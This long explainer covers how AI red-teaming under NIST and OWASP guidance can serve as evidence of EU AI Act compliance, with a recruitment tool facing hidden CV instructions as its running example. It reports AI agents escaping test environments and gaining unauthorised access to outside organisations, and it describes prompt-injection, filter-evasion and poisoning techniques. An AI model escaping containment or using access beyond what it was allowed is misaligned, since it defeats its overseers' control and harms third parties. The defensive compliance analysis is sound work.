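The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, and companies with systemic-risk models received extra questions about Article 55, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents model providers. The AI Office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing and opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and downstream providers. The software firm with the recruitment tool can therefore report the laboratory directly to the AI Office if it believes the laboratory is breaking its duties.

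Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, described some of the questions in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. They covered how companies protect models against theft, what access they give external evaluators, and what they do with outside safety recommendations. The Commission also asked how companies monitor a model after release. Virkkunen did not name the recipients. The questions about external evaluators suggest that the AI Office cares about outside testing even though Article 55 does not require it. A company that ignores a simple request can receive a second one, and risks a fine if it still does not answer.

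The most serious questions so far concern tests that went wrong. In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three organisations during testing. In September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, citing the news agency AFP).

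In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was looking into OpenAI and Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), summarizing the Euronews article, reported that the AI Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. The Commission later asked how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are harder to monitor, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026), which cites the news site Rapporteur.

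On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). As of 6 December, the Commission had not announced formal proceedings or an evaluation of either company's models under Article 92.

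It is uncertain whether the Act covers these incidents. The companies can invoke the Act's exemption for research and testing before a product reaches the market, but Bloomberg's unnamed sources said the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. That argument is stronger if the tested model was already on sale, or if the company was developing it for sale and skipped an assessment it should have made during development.

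OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed the Code, which recognises that signatories should assess systemic risk during development too. This makes it awkward for them to argue that safety during testing is outside the AI Office's remit. But the Commission fines companies for breaking the Act, and a voluntary code cannot widen the Act's scope, so their signatures do not settle the legal question.

### Objections to the Code and to its enforcement

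Meta said it declined to sign the Code because it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. The rules on external evaluators give this objection some support. The usual reply is that the Code is voluntary and that Article 55(2) lets Meta comply in another way. Companies still face some pressure to sign, because those that do not can expect more questions, and the AI Office will probably compare their measures with the Code, the only approach the Commission has formally found adequate.

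In their July 2025 statement, the drafters warned that hundreds of models could pass the Act's computing threshold within a few years, although they had written the chapter for the few providers at the frontier. They suggested that the Commission raise the threshold or make it easier to contest. The Code already allows smaller companies to submit less detailed Model Reports, and a model that is similarly safe to an earlier one may not need external evaluation. Neither concession would help a medium-sized company whose first large model is above the threshold but far from the frontier.

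Civil society groups, by contrast, worry that the AI Office relies too much on companies' own reports. The Future Society, CeSIA, Pour Demain and researchers including Stuart Russell wrote an open letter, summarised by Uuk, asking the EU to build the capacity to verify providers' claims about computing power and evaluation results. They also asked it to use its full range of powers, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market.

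The Commission now has extensive rights of access and procedures for hiring experts. The Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026) welcomed the draft of those procedures and made seven recommendations for improvement. But a right to inspect model weights is of little use without people who know how to examine them. The Code's drafters wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff, with pay and recruitment that could compete for specialists. Until the Commission completes and publishes an evaluation, outsiders cannot tell how well it can check a laboratory's results.

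### A provider that did not sign and relies on NIST

A laboratory that has a model with systemic risk and has not signed the Code may base its red-teaming on NIST guidance, but it must show the Commission that its approach is adequate. As with the recruitment tool, naming the framework is not enough.

The laboratory would need evidence for each duty in Article 55. Red-team results can help show that it has met the duty to evaluate the model and part of the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks. It would need separate evidence that it reports serious incidents and protects the model's weights from theft, because red-team results are little evidence of either.

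A practical way to prepare the file is to compare it with the Code, measure by measure, and explain every difference. The laboratory does not have to copy the Code's methods, but the comparison would show the AI Office which parts of the file to examine.

| Subject in the Code | What the laboratory could show | What would probably not be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Full capabilities | Results from a version with few safeguards, using tools and repeated attempts | Refusal rates for the public version |
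| Safeguards under attack | Attack success rates, with the attackers' skill, time and access | One run through a stored list of prompts |
| Acceptable risk | Measurable limits, a safety margin and the reasons for both | A statement that managers reviewed the results |
| External evaluation | An independent report, or a reasoned case for doing without one | The name of a consultancy |
| Evidence for the AI Office | Scoring rules, full results and sample transcripts | A single overall score |
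| Changes after release | A record of what prompted new tests and what they found | One report from before the launch |

The file might contain a result such as 500 jailbreak attempts with a success rate of 0.5%. If attempts are independent and each has a 0.5% chance of working, an attacker who makes 500 of them still has a 92% chance of at least one success. Whether this is acceptable depends on what a success produces. One rude answer would matter little for systemic risk, but one complete set of instructions for a dangerous pathogen could be a disaster. The laboratory would therefore have to report what the successful attacks produced as well as how often they worked.

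The laboratory could easily defend some differences from the Code, such as using another report format or organising its risk tiers differently. It would find it harder to explain why no outsider had tested the model. Article 55 does not require external testing, but without it the laboratory would have to convince the AI Office that its own team was skilled, well resourced and free to report bad news. If the documents left doubts, the AI Office could ask to run its own tests on the model.

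## What the NIST AI Risk Management Framework can show

A provider that follows the NIST AI Risk Management Framework can show an authority how it chose its tests, who ran them and what it did with the results. It cannot use the framework to prove that its product is secure enough, because NIST lets each organisation decide how much risk to accept. NIST's companion documents suggest ways to red-team generative AI and name the attacks, but they set no pass mark either.

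### Four functions and the records they produce

NIST released version 1.0 of the framework in January 2023 for voluntary use, according to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page. The framework divides risk management into four functions. Govern covers an organisation's policies and responsibilities. Map covers what a system is for, whom it affects and what could go wrong. Measure covers testing and tracking those risks, and Manage covers deciding what to do about them.

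The firm with the recruitment tool might begin by naming a manager who can stop a release (Govern). It would then record the risk from hidden instructions in CVs (Map), test how often such instructions change a ranking (Measure), and decide whether to fix the tool, sell it as it is or stop the release (Manage).

NIST divides the functions into subcategories, each worded as an outcome. Under Measure 2.7, for example, the organisation evaluates and documents the security and resilience of its system. A firm could claim this outcome whether it attempted three attacks or 300.

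A company that uses the framework produces policies, a list of risks, test reports and records of decisions. NIST does not inspect these documents or issue a certificate. The company can include them in the technical documentation under point 7 of Annex IV, where an authority would judge them on their contents.

### What NIST suggests for testing

The most detailed advice on generative AI is in NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), usually called the Generative AI Profile or AI 600-1. A profile applies the framework to a particular technology or setting. This one describes twelve risks, including confidently stated false output, leaks of personal data and help with weapons. It suggests numbered actions for many of the framework's subcategories.

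| Subcategory | Subject | One of the suggested actions |
|---|---|---|
| Measure 1.1 | Choice of metrics | Record which risks the company cannot measure, and why |
| Measure 1.3 | Independent review | Check that the testers did not help develop the model |
| Measure 2.5 | Validity and reliability | Avoid broad conclusions from narrow or anecdotal tests |
| Measure 2.6 | Safety | Regularly test whether people can get around the safeguards |
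| Measure 2.7 | Security and resilience | Red-team the system with prompt injection and other attacks |
| Measure 2.8 | Transparency and accountability | Keep the instructions given to red-teamers |
| Measure 2.10 | Privacy | Red-team the system for leaks of training data and confidential information |
| Measure 2.11 | Fairness and bias | Compare the system's performance across demographic groups |
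| Measure 2.13 | Quality of the metrics | Estimate measurement error and check that each metric captures the intended concept |
| Measure 4.2 | Results in use | Repeat adversarial testing at regular intervals |

The red-teaming action under Measure 2.7 covers three groups of attacks. In the first, someone abuses the system to attack others, such as by having it write malicious code. The second is attacks on generative AI, such as prompt injection. The third comes from older research on machine learning and includes data poisoning, membership inference (finding out whether a particular record was in the training data) and sponge examples, which are inputs designed to waste computing power. The recruitment firm would focus mostly on the second group. For all three groups, NIST doesn't specify how many attempts to make, how skilled the attacker should be or how to score the results.

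The action under Measure 2.13 can determine whether a test result is meaningful. Suppose the firm counts an attack as successful whenever an applicant's ranking changes. Language models often give slightly different answers to the same input, so the ranking might also change in 2% of runs with no hidden instruction. The firm would then expect about 6 apparent successes in 300 attempts even if every attack failed, which is above its limit of 1%. Running the same CVs without the hidden text would show how often the ranking changes without an attack.

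In one respect this advice is stricter than the Act. Measure 1.3 calls for assessors from outside the company or internal experts who were not front-line developers of the system. The Act's internal control procedure, under which the recruitment firm assesses its own tool, has no such condition. A file that names separate testers and includes the instructions they received would therefore give an inspector more than the procedure requires.

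### Who does the red-teaming

NIST describes four types of AI red-teaming, which differ in who carries out the attacks.

- **General public:** ordinary users attack the system, drawing on their own experience. This works better with large groups.
- **Expert:** specialists in a field such as medicine or cybersecurity attack it.
- **Combination:** experts check or rewrite prompts that members of the public have written.
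- **Human and AI:** a generative model produces attacks alongside a human team. This can cost less than using people alone, and people and models may be better at finding different kinds of harm.

The recruitment firm might use the first type to learn what an ordinary applicant would try and the second to learn what a determined one could achieve. Combining the results would be misleading. If 200 members of the public make one attempt each and all fail, while a specialist succeeds in 10 of 100 attempts, the combined attack success rate is 3.3%, even though the public's rate is 0% and the specialist's is 10%.

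The profile treats red-teaming as a form of "structured public feedback", along with focus groups, surveys and field tests, whereas the draft European cybersecurity standard treats it as a security test. NIST's red teams look for inaccurate and discriminatory output as well as security holes, so a report headed "NIST red-teaming" may contain little about attacks. The firm should state which kind of failure its testers looked for.

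NIST also warns that current methods of testing before release may be inadequate or may not match the conditions of real use, and that jailbreaking tests may not assess reliability systematically. It advises analysing red-team results further before using them to make decisions. A provider that cites the profile should expect an authority to ask what the provider did in response.

### A common vocabulary for attacks

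A test report is more useful if its reader can tell exactly which attack the testers tried. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's taxonomy numbered AI 100-2, classifies attacks by the type of AI, the stage at which the attacker strikes, and the attacker's goals, access and knowledge. It gives each kind of attack an identifier, such as NISTAML.015 for indirect prompt injection, which includes instructions hidden in a CV as white text. Indirect prompt injection appears under three goals because it can disrupt a system, corrupt its output or expose private data.

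A provider can use the identifiers to link its test records to the five types of vulnerability in Article 15(5). NIST did not draw up the following comparison, and a provider that used one like it would have to defend the matches itself.

| Type in Article 15(5) | Closest entries in the taxonomy | Quality of the match |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Data poisoning (.013), backdoor poisoning (.023) | Close |
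| Model poisoning | Supply-chain model poisoning (.051) | Close |
| Adversarial examples or model evasion | Evasion (.022), prompt injection (.018), indirect prompt injection (.015) | Close, but spread over separate lists for predictive and generative AI |
| Confidentiality attacks | Membership inference (.033), prompt extraction (.035), data extraction (.038) | Close |
| Model flaws | No single entry | Weak, because the taxonomy leaves out flaws that cause failures without an attacker |

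In June 2025, NIST noted in the publication record for *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) that it had found an error on page x, part of the index of attacks. It is worth checking that record before copying identifiers from the 2025 edition.

The taxonomy may also help a provider explain why it did not run a test. Vassilev and colleagues call the design of models that withstand supply-chain poisoning "a critical open problem", and say that motivated adversaries can get past many existing defences against model poisoning. The recruitment firm, which has no access to the laboratory's weights, could cite this to show that the difficulty is not just a lack of effort, but it would still have to describe what it did instead.

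The firm cannot use the taxonomy to decide when to stop testing. The taxonomy makes no recommendation on how much risk is acceptable, because that depends on the application. It also states that it "does not establish any legal standard or any other legal requirement or defense".

### Revisions and newer guidance in 2026

NIST is replacing several of these documents. On 9 December 2026 it released a draft of its "SI Risk Management Framework 2.0", the successor to version 1.0, for public comment (NIST, 2026). The draft keeps the names of the four functions. "SI" stands for super intelligence, a term that NIST's newest publications use where older ones had "AI". The change is smaller than it sounds. The summary of the new attack taxonomy, for instance, is almost the same as the 2025 edition's, with "SI systems" in place of "AI systems". A provider that cites the new documents in an EU file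 should explain the change in terminology, since the Act defines and regulates "AI systems".

| Document | Subject | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI RMF 1.0 | Risk management in general | Published January 2023; draft successor released 9 December 2026 |
| AI 600-1 | Generative AI | Published July 2024 as a companion to version 1.0 |
| AI 100-2 | Attack taxonomy | Edition of March 2025; draft successor SP 2400-102 open for comment until 18 December |
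| AI 200-2 | Designing an evaluation | Draft of August 2026; comments closed 6 October |
| Draft on uplift | Measuring how much AI helps people with a task | Draft of 24 November 2026 |
| Key practices on incidents | Accidents during training and evaluation | Version 1.0, October 2026 |

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change from its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), according to a note now above the framework's original text. The revision may matter for equality law, although the instruction does not mention bias testing. A European provider has to consider discrimination whatever NIST decides, and the Commission names large-scale disinformation as an example of systemic risk. The provider should therefore take its list of risks from the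 Act and use NIST for methods.

The new attack taxonomy concentrates on agents, which are AI systems that can take actions such as sending email or running code. NIST (2026) has a separate index for attacks on agents. NIST already calls the AI 100-2 series "historical" on the page for the new draft, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin et al., 2026). If the recruitment firm later lets its tool email applicants or book interviews, a hidden instruction could do more than change a ranking, and the 2025 identifiers may no longer be specific enough.

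NIST's AI 200-2, the TEVV-Athlon framework, covers how to design an evaluation. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), describes a four-stage method for organisations to build their own assessments instead of relying on "one-size-fits-all tests". That suits the recruitment firm, which has to choose metrics that fit its product. It suits a frontier laboratory less well because, to satisfy Article 55, the laboratory would have to argue that the method is standardised even if each resulting test is unique.

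NIST also runs its own evaluations. Its ARIA 0.1 pilot combined model testing, red-teaming and field testing, and collected both expert judgements and the human testers' impressions (NIST, 2025). In July 2026, NIST opened a platform that grades models in selected areas on data reserved for that purpose (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). Developers cannot train a model on questions they have never seen, so a good score on such data is more convincing than one on a public benchmark.

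For frontier models, the most relevant work comes from a centre within NIST. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and by October 2026 was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. As the US AI Safety Institute, it released a second draft of NIST AI 800-1, guidelines on the misuse of powerful models, for comment until March 2025. Its newest draft is *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Uplift is the difference a model makes to what a person can do. A laboratory that signed the EU Code of Practice may need to measure uplift for its risk tiers.

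The centre and two other US agencies also wrote ten voluntary practices for handling accidents. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) covers cases in which an agent takes significant, uninstructed actions that break its operator's controls. It advises laboratories to keep evidence, check that containment works before they restart the agent, and notify government. A laboratory could use these practices to organise its response to test escapes like those the AI Office questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about.

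### A NIST-based record compared with the Act

The table assumes that a provider has applied the framework and the Generative AI Profile seriously and kept full records.

| Requirement of the Act | What the record could supply | What would still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Article 9: find and reduce risks to people | Map records, including legal risks, likely impacts and feedback from outsiders | Proof that the company looked for every relevant risk to health, safety and fundamental rights |
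| Article 9(8): test against metrics and thresholds set beforehand | Chosen metrics (Measure 1.1) and a comparison with a pre-defined tolerance (Manage 2.2) | A threshold justified by the purpose of the system |
| Article 15(4): resist errors and faults | Tests of validity, reliability and safe failure (Measure 2.5 and 2.6) | Reasons why the measured level is appropriate |
| Article 15(5): resist attack | Red-team results (Measure 2.7), labelled with the attack taxonomy | Coverage of all the relevant types of vulnerability and a defensible level of resistance |
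| Article 17: quality management system | Govern policies, test schedules, monitoring plans and incident procedures | A strategy for complying with the Act, and procedures for dealing with EU authorities |
| Article 55: evaluate models with systemic risk | Expert red-teaming on weapons and cyberattacks, with tests of safeguards | Evaluation of loss of control, and evidence on the model's full capabilities |
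| Article 55: other duties | Incident records and general security measures | Reports to the AI Office and evidence that the weights are protected |

The profile has a gap on loss of control because NIST limited it to risks for which there was evidence in 2024 and left out "speculative risks" from more advanced systems. Its account of biological weapons is also dated. It cites research in which language models gave little more help than a search engine, and limits that finding to the models of the time. A laboratory that copied this assessment into a file for a 2026 model would be relying on tests of much older models.

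### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

A profile reflects the "requirements, risk tolerance, and resources" of whoever uses the framework. Suppose the recruitment firm decides it can tolerate a 5% attack success rate. Its testers make 300 attempts, 9 succeed, and the firm records a rate of 3% and releases the tool. It has followed NIST's advice, but an authority applying Article 15 would want to know why 5% was an appropriate limit, and the firm would need a better reason than that its management chose it.

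NIST expects users to take legal requirements into account, so the firm could avoid this weakness by adopting Articles 9 and 15 as its requirements and basing its risk tolerance on the harm to applicants. This would make the file much stronger, but the strength would come from the firm's reasoning about the Act. Another company could follow the same NIST document and produce a file of little value.

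It also matters whose losses the company counts. If a retailer receives 1,000 applications and 50 contain hidden instructions, a 3% success rate means one or two applicants cheat their way up the ranking. The retailer will hardly notice, because it still has plenty of good candidates. But an honest applicant pushed off the shortlist loses the chance of a job, and the Act exists to protect people in that position.

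NIST states on its framework page that the aim is to manage risks to "individuals, organizations, and society", and its generative AI profile recommends measuring bias between groups and consulting affected communities. The common objection that voluntary frameworks protect only the company is therefore overstated for NIST's framework. But the organisation still sets its own risk tolerance, and nothing in the framework stops it from giving its own interests more weight.

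### ISO/IEC 42001 and the Joint Research Centre's objections

Unlike the NIST framework, ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, allows independent bodies to audit a company against it and issue a certificate. It was the obvious candidate among existing voluntary frameworks for the Act's quality management standard, but the European standards bodies wrote EN 18286 instead.

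In 2024 the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's scientific service, published *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*. The brief found that existing international standards tend to protect the objectives of organisations that use AI, whereas the Act is about risks to individuals. It also found that these standards focus on how an organisation runs itself, while the Act needs standards that cover the product from first design to monitoring after sale. The brief does not necessarily reflect the Commission's official position, but the Commission later objected to ISO/IEC 42001 partly on the same ground.

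The brief also calls for standards that set security objectives and specify how testing should verify them, mainly for the whole system, since protections for a single component may fail. It notes that international standards did not yet address many modern systems, including those based on generative AI. NIST does better than ISO did here, because its profile and taxonomy address generative AI directly.

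The NIST framework fails another of the JRC's tests more clearly than ISO/IEC 42001 does. According to the JRC, documents that contain only guidance and recommendations "cannot be used for presumption of conformity". A harmonised standard has to contain requirements that a provider can either meet or fail. The Generative AI Profile consists of suggested actions, so the Commission could not simply adopt it. A standards body would first have to turn the suggestions into requirements.

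The JRC still thought that a European standard could refer to some clauses of ISO/IEC 42001. A certificate is also worth keeping on file because it shows that an outsider examined the company's procedures. But if the recruitment firm had both a certificate and a NIST-based red-team report, only the report would contain evidence about hidden instructions in CVs, and the firm would have written that report itself.

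### Roadmaps, crosswalks and percentages

EU officials have worked with NIST's ideas without giving them legal force. In December 2022 the EU–US Trade and Technology Council, a forum for officials from both sides, published a joint roadmap on trustworthy AI and risk management. The roadmap contained plans to cooperate on shared terms, international standards and tools for measuring risk. It was a political plan agreed well before the AI Act became law, and it did not commit EU authorities to accept tests based on NIST's framework.

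NIST also publishes crosswalks, tables that match its framework to other documents. One from January 2023 covers a draft of the AI Act that was still under negotiation. It compares broad characteristics such as safety and transparency, and it predates the final wording of Article 15 and all of Article 55. A crosswalk can help a company find related passages, but it doesn't show whether the company followed them.

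Some compliance vendors advertise that NIST work covers a percentage of the AI Act. Such a figure means little unless the vendor explains what it counted, how it weighted each item and what it accepted as a match. Suppose a vendor takes the five types of vulnerability in Article 15(5), finds a close NIST equivalent for four and announces 80% coverage. A customer that has tested only for prompt injection has still dealt with only one of the five, and if 40 of its 300 injection attempts succeeded, it has not shown adequate resistance to that one either.

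The AI Act contains no rule that protects a company from liability for the reason that it follows NIST's framework, though vendors also describe the framework as this kind of "safe harbor".

The phrase does have a basis in some American state law. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since 1 January 2026, protects a company from liability for a violation it discovers through testing, including adversarial testing and red-teaming. It also protects a company that finds a violation through an internal review and substantially complies with the most recent version of NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognised framework. Colorado's AI law, as passed in 2024, would have given a similar defence to companies that found and corrected a violation and otherwise complied with NIST's framework or ISO/IEC 42001, but the state postponed the law before it took effect.

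One red-team report could therefore have very different legal consequences for a company that sells the same tool in Texas and the EU. In Texas, a company that finds the weakness itself may be protected from liability. Under Article 20 of the AI Act, a provider that has reason to think its high-risk system does not comply must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. Using a NIST method to find the problem gives the provider no immunity, and the report shows the authority when the provider learned of it.

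## What OWASP's guides can show

A provider can use OWASP's guides to show which attacks its testers tried and how they organised the work, but not to show that they tried enough attacks or that the product resists enough of them. OWASP leaves each organisation to decide what is enough. Some OWASP material has probably made it into the draft European cybersecurity standard, though most of the evidence comes from OWASP's own participants.

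### Five documents that people confuse

A provider that writes only "tested against OWASP" in its file could mean any of five documents.

| Document | Current version | Who makes it | What a tester can do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10 for LLM Applications | 2026 edition, August 2026 | The GenAI Security Project, using a vote and incident data | Check a list of threats for obvious gaps |
| Top 10 for Agentic Applications | First edition, December 2025 | The GenAI Security Project | Do the same for AI that can take actions |
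| GenAI Red Teaming Guide | Version 1.0, January 2025 | The GenAI Security Project | Plan an exercise from scoping to retesting |
| AI Testing Guide | Version 1 | A separate group of OWASP volunteers | Choose tests that go beyond security, such as tests for bias |
| AI Exchange | Website, updated continuously | 83 credited contributors | Look up a threat, the defences against it and ways to test them |

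OWASP's best-known guide is the Top 10 for LLM Applications, a ranked list of security risks in software built on large language models (LLMs). Earlier editions relied on practitioners' judgement alone. For the latest edition, *OWASP GenAI LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), the OWASP GenAI Security Project also collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. The practitioners' vote still counts for three-quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one-quarter. According to ReversingLabs, a software security company, the project's leaders did not want a single noisy year of data to override the vote.

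Security vendor Invicti's summary, *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), distinguishes OWASP's LLM list, which covers models used as components of an application, from its agentic list, which covers models that act, using tools and a memory that lasts between sessions. The recruitment firm needs only the LLM list while its tool ranks CVs, but should use both if the tool starts emailing applicants.

The AI Testing Guide covers more than security. Hacker Noob Tips' *OWASP AI Testing Guide v1* discusses bias and fairness failures as well as prompt injection, data leaks and false output.

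The AI Exchange is a 383-page reference website. Rob van der Veer, a Dutch specialist in AI and software security, founded it in 2022, according to OWASP AI Exchange's *AI Security Overview*. Anyone can propose a change, and contributors must disclose significant help from AI. OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing* tells testers to define their objectives, study the system and identify likely threats before designing attacks. Because the text keeps changing, a provider that cites the site should keep a dated copy of the pages it used.

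Security companies sponsor the GenAI Security Project, and some contribute to its lists. OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) announced F5 and WitnessAI as new sponsors in September and reported more than 10,000 downloads of the LLM list in its first 48 hours. The downloads show that people want the list, but they don't show that a product tested against it is secure.

### The Red Teaming Guide's four phases

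OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* (2025) is the most useful of the five for planning an exercise. It sets out four phases, each with a checklist, starting with the model and ending with the people who use the product.

In the model phase, testers examine the model on its own. They try to recover training data or hidden instructions, get past the model's refusals and test whether it treats demographic groups differently. They also check where the model came from and whether someone could have tampered with it. The recruitment firm would have to ask the laboratory for evidence on both points. OWASP suggests several documents for this phase, including a vulnerability report, a robustness assessment and an analysis of ethics and bias. If the responsible people sign and date them, they can go into the technical documentation as test reports under Annex IV.

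The implementation phase covers the protections around the model, such as its operator's instructions, its filters and any database it searches. Testers try to get past the filters by spreading an attack over several messages, asking the model to play a role or switching languages. They also plant false material in the database. Tests for instructions hidden in CVs belong mainly in this phase. The firm's filter might catch "rank this applicant first" in English but miss the same instruction in Portuguese.

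During the system phase, testers attack the rest of the product, including its servers, software libraries and access controls. They check whether the model's output can make another program run code, and whether an attacker can run up the firm's computing bill, which OWASP calls "denial of wallet". Much of this is conventional security testing. The firm needs it because Article 15(5) also covers conventional attacks, which the draft European standard leaves out.

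The runtime phase concerns the people and programs that rely on the output. Testers look for staff who trust the AI too much, decisions that no human checks and actions that nobody can trace. The firm could give recruiters a deliberately flawed ranking and count how many notice. The result would be weak evidence of resistance to attack, but it would help with Article 14 of the Act, which requires human oversight and mentions over-reliance on a system's output.

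The phases overlap. OWASP places filters and prompt design in the implementation phase, but its checklist for the system phase also covers them. Some items are obscure, such as "thermal/mechanical prompt attacks", which is listed without explanation. The firm should therefore describe each test it ran instead of recording that it completed a phase.

OWASP calls the guide an introductory primer and its checklists "a concise list of techniques rather than fully fleshed-out methodologies". A frontier laboratory would struggle to present the checklists as the standardised protocols that Article 55 requires, because two teams could tick the same item after running very different tests.

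The guide is stronger on how to organise and record an exercise. It lists eleven activities, from scoping to a report on the retest. The recruitment firm should keep the original report and the retest report, because together they show what the weakness was and whether the repair worked.

OWASP also advises security, legal and risk staff to agree on thresholds. Doing so before testing would fit the Act's rule that providers must set their thresholds in advance. Because a model may refuse a prompt once and obey it later, OWASP recommends trying each prompt several times, and gives the example of flagging one that succeeds after 15 attempts. Fifteen attempts may still be too few, because a prompt that works 5% of the time has a 46% chance of failing all 15.

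An authority could cite OWASP against a provider whose only evidence is a score from an automated tool. OWASP warns that a model may pass most of a tool's tests and still be insecure, because it might fail others. A model may also fail because the tests suit a different kind of model. People still have to check whether the tool scored the answers correctly.

The guide is nearly two years old. The OWASP GenAI Security Project's *Red Teaming & Evaluation* page still lists it, along with newer criteria for choosing a red-teaming vendor. The guide includes a short list of tasks for testing agents, but it came out eleven months before the agentic Top 10.

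### The LLM list compared with Article 15(5)

The 2026 LLM list has an appendix that matches its entries to nine other frameworks, but according to Invicti the AI Act is not among them. The OWASP GenAI Security Project covers the Act separately in its *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026), which links 51 vulnerabilities to 25 frameworks. As with NIST's crosswalks, a provider can use it to find relevant provisions but must justify each match for its own product.

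The table below makes a narrower comparison, which is not OWASP's, with the five types of vulnerability in Article 15(5).

| Entry in the 2026 list | Closest type in Article 15(5) | Fit | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Prompt injection | Adversarial examples or model evasion | Good | An attacker's input makes the model behave wrongly |
| 2. Sensitive information disclosure | Confidentiality attacks | Good | Covers stolen data, but also accidental leaks |
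| 3. Excessive agency | None | Poor | The system lets the model do too much |
| 4. Supply chain | Model poisoning | Partial | Covers tampered models, but also other supplied components |
| 5. Data and model poisoning | Data poisoning and model poisoning | Good | One entry covers two of the Act's types |
| 6. Unbounded consumption | Confidentiality attacks, for model copying only | Poor | Mostly concerns cost and availability |
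| 7. Misinformation | None | Poor | A model can be wrong without an attacker |
| 8. Hidden context exposure | Confidentiality attacks | Good | An attacker extracts the operator's instructions |
| 9. Vector and embedding weaknesses | Data poisoning and confidentiality attacks | Partial | Concerns the database a model searches, while the Act refers to training data |
| 10. Improper output handling | None | Poor | Another program trusts the model's output without checking it |

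The fifth type in the Act, model flaws, has no entry of its own. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* attributes excessive agency to excessive functionality, permissions and autonomy, which are mostly choices about the system around the model rather than flaws in the model itself. Suppose the recruitment tool has permission to delete applications, and a hidden instruction makes it delete a rival's. The instruction is an attack under Article 15(5), but the damage is worse because the firm gave the tool a permission it didn't need. The firm should also address that permission in its risk management under Article 9 and its human oversight under Article 14.

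Misinformation belongs mainly under the Act's rules on accuracy and errors, such as when the tool invents a degree for an applicant without being attacked. But Article 15(5) applies if the applicant used hidden text to make the tool invent the degree. A test report therefore has to record both the false statement and how the testers produced it.

The firm can't ignore an entry just because it matches none of the five types. The general duty in Article 15(5) also covers attempts to alter a system's performance, such as flooding the tool with compute-heavy requests until it stops working.

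Some legal requirements have no entry among the ten risks. Discrimination has none, although Infosecurity Magazine mentions bias as a possible result of prompt injection and biased data as a cause of misinformation. The Red Teaming Guide and the AI Testing Guide do include bias, so it matters which OWASP document the firm names in its file.

The list also omits most systemic risks. It has no entry for help with biological weapons or for a model that escapes its operator's control, although its entry on excessive agency overlaps with the second. Its misinformation entry concerns a model's mistakes, whereas the large-scale disinformation that worries the Commission is usually deliberate. These omissions are reasonable in a list for application developers, but a frontier laboratory can't rely on it for Article 55. The Red Teaming Guide covers slightly more of these risks, since it includes tests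 of whether a model will write attack code.

### Why covering all ten entries proves little

Each entry in OWASP's top ten is a broad category of risk, so two firms could report that they had tested all ten after doing very different amounts of testing. For prompt injection, one firm could try a single instruction hidden in white text, while another could try thousands in different languages, file formats and images. Neither could say what share of possible attacks it had tried, because nobody knows how many there are.

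The ranking also covers LLM applications in general. Supply chain risk is fourth and misinformation seventh, but in a recruitment tool, an invented qualification may be a bigger danger than a compromised software library. The firm has to set its own priorities based on who could be harmed and how.

The vote and the incident data ranked some risks very differently. On incidents alone, prompt injection would not have made the top ten, while misinformation would have been near the top. OWASP says companies work hard to stop prompt injection, so fewer successful attacks reach public databases. That is plausible, but many victims may also never notice an attack. A recruiter who receives a manipulated ranking, for example, has little reason to report it. The incident count can't be used to distinguish between these explanations, so a provider shouldn't treat a lack of recorded incidents as evidence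 that its defences work.

OWASP also reuses entry numbers for different risks. LLM07 was system prompt leakage in the 2025 edition and is misinformation in the 2026 edition. LLM03 changed from supply chain to excessive agency. If a file contains only the line "LLM07: passed", an inspector can't tell which risk the firm tested.

OWASP advises developers to assume that attackers will sometimes fool the model, and to limit the damage when they do. Jason Soroko of the security company Sectigo told ReversingLabs that every defence against prompt injection "lowers probability without reaching zero". Limiting the damage works well for an agent that might delete files, since the developer can remove its permission to delete them. It works less well for the recruitment tool, because a false ranking does harm by itself unless a recruiter catches it. So the firm still needs to measure how often attacks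 succeed and justify the rate it accepts.

### OWASP's part in the European standard

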